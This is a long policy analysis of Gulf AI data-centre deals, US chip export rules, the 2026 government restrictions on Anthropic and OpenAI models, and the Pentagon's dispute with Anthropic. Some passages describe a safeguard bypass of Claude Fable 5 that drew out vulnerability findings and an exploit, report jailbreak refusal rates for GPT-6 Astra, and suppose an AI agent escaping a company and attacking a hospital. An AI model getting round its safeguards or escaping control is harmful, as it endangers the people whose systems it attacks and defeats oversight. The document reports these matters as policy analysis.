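Data-centre companies in Texas had to satisfy a governor who faced elections and lost one. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, hereditary rulers control the land, the electricity and the largest investment funds. When President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, he agreed to let both countries buy large numbers of advanced American AI chips. Critics feared that he was giving autocracies, countries whose rulers do not face free elections, lasting control of some of the world's most powerful computing. By late 2026 most of that computing had not been built, and the US government still decided who could buy the chips.

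### What the two countries announced

The larger project is the UAE-US AI Campus, a 26-square-kilometre site near Abu Dhabi with room for about 5 gigawatts of data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the US. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster involving OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The project is led by G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the US, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

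Saudi Arabia's plans centre on Humain, an AI company that its Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes Humain's plan to install 500 megawatts each of AMD and Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In November 2025 Musk's xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promised up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh.

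MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was one of the first shareholders in Stargate in the US. It buys stakes in technology companies and did not announce a campus of its own in May 2025.

| Project or company | Announced | Chips the US has allowed | Running in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus (G42) | 5 gigawatts, including Stargate UAE's 1 gigawatt | 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 | First 200 megawatts due by the end of the year, opening unconfirmed in October |
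| Humain | More than 6 gigawatts by 2034 | Reportedly 35,000 in November 2025 | AMD systems of undisclosed size; 14 megawatts of Nvidia systems due by the end of the year |
| AWS and Humain in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 chips | No separate figure | Up to 50 megawatts due by 2028 |
| MGX | No campus of its own | Officials promise to look favourably on applications | None announced |

### Delays and damage

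Reports differ on how close Stargate UAE is to opening. An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that work "never stopped", and the newspaper's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* describes the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. But in late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed and that everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

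The war between Iran and the US and Israel, which began in February 2026, has made the plan harder to carry out. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Sources told Reuters that the UAE now expects to spread the rest of the campus over several sites, put some facilities underground and add air defences. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the computers would make them harder to destroy but less useful for training the largest models, because training works best when the chips are close together.

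At full load, the campus would also need about a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE now uses. The National reports that the country consumed 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres used about 3. Stargate UAE alone, at full load, would need almost three times as much as those data centres used. State companies are building a solar and battery project to supply 1 gigawatt day and night from 2027, and a gas plant of the same size for data centres. These companies can plan the power plants, the grid and much of the demand together, which American developers cannot do.

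Humain has changed its plans so often that its progress is hard to judge. In August 2025 its chief executive expected to open sites of up to 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that some AMD systems were serving customers by September 2026. Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia covers 14 megawatts from late 2026 and another 70 from mid-2027. Yet EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) says Humain is aiming for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027. All of Saudi Arabia's data centres, including those that do not run AI, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026.

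The AWS project seems to have shrunk. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) announced up to 150,000 chips, but ten months later the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) promised up to 50 megawatts by 2028 in *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). At the same power per chip as Humain's Nvidia order, 50 megawatts would run 15,000 to 21,000 chips. The real number could be higher because AWS will also use its own Trainium chips, and more capacity may follow.

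### From the diffusion rule to a list of approved buyers

Joe Biden's administration issued the diffusion rule in January 2025. Under it, close allies could buy as many advanced AI chips as they liked, countries of concern could buy none, and everyone else, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced a cap. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The older export controls remained, so sellers still needed a Commerce Department licence to ship advanced chips to either country.

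The next day officials announced a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. The licences came later and were much smaller. In October 2025 the department allowed exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The following month G42 got permission to buy 35,000 GB300 chips. Saudi Compute, an unsigned website and the weakest source for any figure here, reports that Humain got a licence for the same number. If each chip uses about as much power as those in Humain's recent order, G42's 35,000 would need around 80 megawatts, less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. American companies would have to bring in the rest of the chips under their own licences.

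In July 2026 the UAE gained much better terms. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who there may now receive advanced chips without a licence:

- Government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, have access with no expiry date.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have access until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or win a new approval.
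- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI have access for themselves and their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE, including state-owned companies, still needs a licence. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. Companies apply to join the list through the commerce secretary, who consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. This gives a few American officials wide discretion over who can build AI in the UAE. The rule took effect without a public comment period because export-control rules don't require one, so a later administration could reverse it just as quickly.

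Saudi Arabia has no comparable status. The consultant Mohammed Soliman, interviewed in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026), suggested that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

### Who can switch it off?

G42 owns the Abu Dhabi campus, but it will not be the main user. The partners in Stargate UAE announced that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. According to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, American customers are expected to use and sell the computing power in a G42 facility. Ownership and use are similarly divided at a campus that Humain is developing at Oxagon, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The Saudi company DataVolt will own and operate the site, and the cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for half of the first 100 megawatts.

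The US can stop further chips from arriving, and OpenAI can withdraw its models. But chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working if the export rules changed. The UAE controls the electricity and the police, so in a serious dispute it could shut the Americans out of their own data centre. It would then have no American customers and no reliable way to replace the chips as they aged.

Washington has already used its control of the supply. In 2023, G42 said it would phase out equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Fortune (2023) presented as a concession to the US government. In February 2026, G42 installed monitoring in its data centres to American specifications. Bloomberg has since reported exploratory talks about selling a majority of G42 to American companies. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* observes that G42 has received a temporary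 permission in return for each concession.

If G42 were sold, it would be harder to describe the campus as a gain for an autocracy. American companies, several of them already very powerful, would instead control more of the world's compute.

### The cryptocurrency deals

Sheikh Tahnoon also has business ties to the Trump family. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats, draws heavily on press investigations into the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial. Trump and his sons launched the company in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who later became Trump's envoy to the Middle East. Four days before Trump took office, an investment vehicle connected with Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for about $500 million. The Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million immediately, and the Witkoff family's at least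 $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1, World Liberty's new digital currency, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty can earn interest on the dollars that back USD1. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% return on the $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family could claim about $30 million.

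The report lists ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, the chip licences and an arms sale, and says they raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. It cites no document or witness showing that Trump or his officials made any decision in return for the money. World Liberty has denied that the investment had anything to do with chips. Trump has said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handle the business.

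Some items on the list are weak evidence of a bargain. Withdrawing the diffusion rule helped every country that had faced a cap, and American chipmakers also wanted it withdrawn. Saudi Arabia, which has no known stake in World Liberty, appears to have received a chip licence the same size as G42's in the same month, though the comparison is imperfect because the Trump family has property ventures there. The UAE's better terms since July 2026 are harder to explain by general policy, but the Commerce Department's stated reason, Emirati help in the war with Iran, is plausible on its own.

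MGX also acquired 15% of TikTok's American business in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX Weigh 45% TikTok Stake, Board Seats* (2025) reported that the administration had encouraged MGX to invest. A 15% stake does not let MGX decide what Americans see, though it could give the firm a voice on the board.

Even if there was no bargain, the payments create a serious conflict of interest. The president decides how easily Tahnoon's company can buy chips, while the president's family profits from Tahnoon's investments. Private payments between leaders could also help them escape outside control. However, a president could enrich his family through oil or property too, so the payments are better evidence about American institutional checks than about AI.

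### Lasting power for unelected rulers?

Critics' first concern about the 2025 agreements was China. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, wanted verifiable safeguards before any agreement went ahead, because G42 had past links to Huawei. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) explains that China might obtain the chips themselves or rent their computing power over the internet. Monitoring inside the data centres should make it harder to hide a transfer of chips, but rental is harder to prevent because the customer never needs to handle them.

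The Senate report supports these worries with press accounts that US intelligence agencies linked G42 to improvements in Chinese missiles, and that Peng once ran a messaging app the agencies considered a surveillance tool for the Emirati government. G42 says its security is "gold-standard". The allegations concern the company's past, and its current safeguards may well be better, but it is worrying to give much more powerful AI to a government accused of spying on its own people through an app.

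The agreements may also give Emirati rulers influence over American companies. Through G42 and MGX, Tahnoon is involved in both a future OpenAI data centre and Stargate's finances. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced a partnership with G42 and the state oil company, ADNOC, on 2 November 2026. OpenAI might hesitate to refuse a request from a ruling family that is its landlord, investor and customer. But it could still manage without the 1 gigawatt in Abu Dhabi if its much larger American sites open as planned.

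Defenders reply that the chips will mostly serve American companies and that refusing to sell them would push the Gulf states towards China, as David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, argued in 2025. G42's behaviour only partly supports this argument. The company gave up Huawei in 2023 to keep its access to American technology, before Trump offered these terms, and it has accepted further conditions since. It would have had less reason to agree if it had an equally good Chinese alternative. But the same history favours selling with conditions over refusing outright, because Washington could not have demanded these concessions if it had nothing to offer.

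### The Gulf's share of world compute

No complete count of the world's AI computing was available in late 2026, but figures for a few American sites allow an upper estimate of the Gulf's share. If the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE and Humain's 14 megawatts of Nvidia systems all open by the end of 2026, the Gulf would have about 300 megawatts, rounded up to allow for Humain's AMD systems and smaller projects. SpaceX's installed chips, Meta's Hyperion site and Amazon's Project Rainier account for about 3.9 gigawatts, so the Gulf would have about 7% of the combined total. Its share of the world total must be much smaller, probably no more than a few per cent, because this comparison leaves out Google, Microsoft, China and most of Meta's and Amazon's data centres. It also leaves out some older American-owned data centres in the Gulf, but they are unlikely to change the result much.

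The chip licences suggest a similar scale. The licences G42 and Humain received in November 2025 covered 70,000 chips in total, while Google alone has agreed to rent about 110,000 from SpaceX.

The Gulf's share would be larger if its plans succeeded. Saudi Arabia's Humain aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034, according to Fortune (2025), which would make it the third-largest provider after the US and China. If its planned 6 gigawatts amount to 6%, the world total would be about 100 gigawatts, and the full 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would add another 5%. Even if Saudi Arabia and the UAE built everything on time, they would host roughly a ninth of the world's AI computing, and foreign companies would use much of it.

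Among autocracies, China is a more serious candidate to lead in AI than the Gulf states. In a survey of AI supercomputers in early 2025, Epoch AI attributed about 15% of their total performance to China and 75% to the US. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines and is now old, but China probably still has more AI computing power than the Gulf. China also has its own chip industry and companies such as DeepSeek that train advanced models, so it depends on American permission far less than G42 does.

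China's access to American chips has also improved, though it remains worse than the UAE's. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the Commerce Department would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China. The bureau now reviews each application separately and attaches conditions. The H200 is from an older generation than the GB300 chips that G42 may buy, but a modest number of H200s could help a Chinese developer more than a large data centre would help a country with few developers of its own.

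### Hosting compute and leading in AI

To lead in AI, a country needs data centers, the ability to use their chips for its own purposes, and people who can train the best models. ADNOC had already built its own language model with the Emirati company AIQ, yet in November 2026 it chose OpenAI's platform to coordinate its production and trading. This suggests that the UAE still depends on American companies for the most advanced systems, even in oil, the industry it knows best.

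Hosting could make it easier for a Gulf government to obtain a leading model. Operators will have to keep copies of their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, in Gulf data centres. xAI also plans to use its first Saudi cluster, of about 18,000 GB300 chips, to support the training of future Grok models, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. A government that stole a leading model's weights could run the model on its own chips without training anything. Rivals would soon surpass that model, and American companies would probably leave. But if AI progress were very fast at the time, or if the model could do the work of AI researchers, even brief access might be very valuable.

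Gulf rulers need far less computing to control their own populations than to overtake American developers. A few thousand chips could run surveillance tools or AI officials for a small country. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. Abu Dhabi investment firms signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 that include AI for public administration. Such systems could improve public services, but they could also reduce the rulers' dependence on human officials. The UAE's rulers face no competitive national elections, and their armed forces can now import the chips without seeking US approval each time.

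## What did treating AI as a national-security matter change?

The US government at first used export controls on AI to decide which countries could buy advanced chips. In June 2026 it applied them to AI models, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models for 18 days. The idea that AI is a matter of national security had begun to shape policy about two years earlier, and its strongest advocates wanted the government to run AI development itself. The government has not done so, but officials have gained early access to new models and a say in who else gets them, mostly without new laws.

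### From an essay to presidential orders

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government control in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He thought AI might do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that millions of automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in a year. He argued that whoever achieved this first might gain a decisive military advantage, but that the leading companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of AI development through what he called "The Project", with the best researchers from several companies working in secure facilities under a government chain of command.

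In a national-security memorandum of October 2024, Joe Biden left AI development to companies, told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and made a small institute in the Commerce Department the companies' main contact for voluntary safety tests. A companion framework barred some uses, such as removing humans from decisions about nuclear weapons.

The following month the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, came much closer to Aschenbrenner's plan. Its first recommendation was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, with long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies. Congress did not create the programme. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, was also promoted with a comparison to the Manhattan Project, but it gives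 scientists AI tools and federal data and does not interfere with the companies.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also relied on private companies and promised them fewer rules. But it kept Biden's institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and told it to test the leading models for security risks. The plan called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work.

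Two directives in the first week of June 2026 went further. One of them, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to measure models' hacking abilities with classified tests. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to choose those partners with officials.

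The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order 06.02.2026* (2026) reports that the draft had allowed the government 90 days, and that some in the industry wanted 14. The companies evidently had some influence on the final order but could not dictate it.

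The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced Biden's memorandum. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to buy the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. They must also ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system the forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though an agency's head can grant exceptions for up to a year.

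Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, described the administration as turning towards caution after leaving companies relatively free for a year and a half. But Fudan University (2026) thought the administration still preferred innovation and light regulation. The White House Accord of September supports Fudan's reading because its audits are voluntary.

Neither directive creates anything like The Project, Aschenbrenner's plan that would have brought the leading developers together. NSPM-11 depends on those developers staying separate, so that the Pentagon has several suppliers to choose from.

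### How a security label can concentrate power

The most direct change is secrecy. The NSA's tests are classified, and officials share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a journalist or a rival company could hardly tell whether the NSA had treated two developers alike. NSPM-11 also has a classified annex. The memorandum cancelled the guidance that went with Biden's memorandum, presumably including the framework with the rule on nuclear weapons, and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy. If some of the new limits are in the annex, the public cannot know whether they are weaker than the old ones.

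The order also narrows access, at least temporarily. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups lists exclusive access to the strongest systems as one of three risk factors. Thirty days of exclusive access would give officials little advantage at the current pace of progress, but it could matter a great deal if AI were automating AI research and improving every week.

Emergency powers let officials act before anyone can object. An export control can take effect immediately, and the 2018 law behind most of these controls exempts them from the usual court review of agency decisions. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it may lose weeks of sales first.

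The AI Now Institute accuses the industry of using the race with China to fight off regulation. The same argument supported opposite policies in 2025, when Biden's conditions were removed, and in 2026, when new models were held back. The president's officials, rather than Congress, made both decisions, so the security framing may affect who makes AI policy more than it affects the policy itself.

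NSPM-11's ban on outside interference, which prevents suppliers from tampering with military AI, is harder to judge. It would make it harder for a company's chief executive to turn the army's own equipment against the state, as happens in one of Forethought's scenarios. But it also stops a company from switching off a system that officials are using illegally. The memorandum requires military AI to operate within the law and makes commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties, but it gives Congress and outside inspectors no role in checking either. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

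The civilian side of AI policy has also moved towards the security agencies. The country's intelligence chief is now responsible for coordinating policy on how AI affects farming and banks. However, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that, as head of the new Super Intelligence Force, he will keep in touch with consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Hindustan Times adds that the force's report to Trump is to cover civil liberties.

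### Who could use the restricted models?

Four cases in 2026 show how these powers worked in practice.

| Model | Who restricted it | Who could use it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview and its successors | Anthropic | Organisations chosen by Anthropic | From April 2026, with no general release |
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Nobody | 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About 20 partners known to the government | 26 June to 9 July |
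| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | OpenAI | Testers chosen by OpenAI, including the US government | From September 2026, with no end date announced |

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April and kept it from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside partners that got the model first so that they could repair their own systems, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. No government told Anthropic to pick them, and other banks had no process for appealing.

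The White House met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 17 April while seeking wider access to the company's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more companies, for a total of about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to concerns about security and computing capacity. So the government was seeking more access to a powerful model while trying to limit other people's, as someone worried about exclusive access would expect.

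But the objection either did not last or had no effect. By early June Anthropic had announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic continued to restrict access, limiting the later Mythos 5.1 to "a small set of vetted organizations".

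Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards for general use. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to both models. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* says the order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

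The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides give very different accounts of how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

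Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller. The method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

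Anthropic's account is more specific, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat its tests. But the company had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and Amazon declined to discuss the details. Anthropic also complained at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm calls the government's action the first known use of export controls of its kind.

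Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The government got more from Anthropic than a repair to the model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test them, quick warning of serious weaknesses, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation,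 but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse the rest while its best product was off the market.

Ten days before the suspension, Trump's order had provided that its section on new AI models did not authorize mandatory licensing. The suspension did not legally contradict the order, because export-control law already allowed officials to block a model and the order left that power in place.

On 25 June, with Fable 5 still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a preview for a small group the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) says the government approved each partner individually.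 OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the company shared the partners' participation with the government, and says this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied having approved anything and said that "no such permission is required or granted". That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's model off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

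The GPT-5.6 case also makes it less likely that the Fable 5 order was simply a punishment for Anthropic, which had been in a public dispute with the Pentagon since early 2026. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to wait. But OpenAI received a request before launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after launch.

OpenAI seems to have decided itself to limit access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions, as its announcement mentions no request from officials. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. The general public would get Astra without those functions, which would go first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and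 companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them.

Each government restriction ended within three weeks, while the two that companies chose themselves had no fixed end. If exclusive access to powerful AI is the danger, these cases suggest that companies were its more lasting source. But officials also obtained early access to future models, and that access will outlast the restrictions.

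All four cases also have the innocent explanation that defenders needed a head start against models that can break into computers. They would be much stronger evidence that the world is heading towards extreme power concentration if officials had kept GPT-5.6 for themselves or granted access in return for political support. Nothing on the public record shows that they did either.

### The case for treating AI as a security matter

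The hacking risk is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could take control of a computer when its user opened a web page. In tests designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for the top version of GPT-5.6. The rest got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI needs other safeguards as well. These results come from OpenAI, which sells cybersecurity services and so benefits if customers think its model is powerful. But OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development, which it seems unlikely to have done just for publicity.

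A company cannot easily defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. NSPM-11 offers developers help with threat intelligence, staff vetting and data centre security. It also covers distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training its own model on the original's answers. If China's government obtained a leading American model, power might well become more concentrated, since China has no free elections or independent courts to restrain how the government used it.

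The most important argument is about accountability. Aschenbrenner thought it would be reckless to let the head of a private company command a superintelligent AI, and that the US government at least had laws, courts, elections and a tested chain of command. Voters, who can remove a president, had no say in who got Mythos. The government also now depends on the companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the NSA, describes the US as a major customer of a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from."

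This argument is strongest for powers that Congress has defined and courts can review. In 2026, the government's role was mostly informal or rested on export-control law that Congress had not written for chatbots. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June order as voluntary in form, but notes that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before their release. The NSA's director is unelected, and voters can't easily judge decisions he bases on secret tests.

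After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists proposals in Congress that would require tests before some models are released. Such a law would bind officials as well as companies.

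### Talks with China

The argument for haste and secrecy assumes that the US and China are in a race that neither can risk losing, but the two governments have not always behaved that way. In November 2024, three days before the US-China commission called for its Manhattan Project, Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi went a little further in September 2026. After their summit, the US announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

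A channel like this could stop an accident from becoming a crisis. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese hospital, officials could quickly explain that the attack was not deliberate. This gives both governments a reason to share information that they would hide if they were only competing. It also weakens the claim that any US restraint only gives China an advantage.

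But rivals often talk while they compete. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for decades. The September agreement would be better evidence of restraint if either country had accepted limits on its own models or let the other check them.

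## What does the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show?

In late February 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and every company that supplies the armed forces. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A court in California has since blocked most of the ban, but an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own contracts.

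### The demand

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute, most of which both sides accept. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a version called Claude Gov, with looser terms of use than the public version. Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

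These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical way to stop it. The Pentagon seemed content with the arrangement. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, one of its large AI contracts.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

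Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons could fade as models improve, but its objection to surveillance would probably grow stronger. A promise to obey the law failed to satisfy Anthropic because a government might lawfully collect scattered records about millions of people and then use AI to build a profile of each one.

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, which would restrict its use in defence contracts. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to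 see how Anthropic could be a security risk if the Pentagon needed Claude enough to compel its supply. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### The ban

Trump posted an order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out.

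Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. It would also have stopped cloud companies with Pentagon contracts from selling Anthropic the computing power it needs to train models.

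The paperwork began afterwards, on Monday 2 March, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Civilian agencies began to obey Trump's post within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed within days. None of these agencies seems to have waited for legal advice or a finding that Claude was dangerous, so the only effective check on the order came from outside the executive branch. Agencies normally follow a president's instructions, though, and an order to stop using a piece of software is not shocking.

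### Why the California court ruled against the government

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the ban while the case continued. In her final order on 27 August, she called the government's measures "illegal and baseless".

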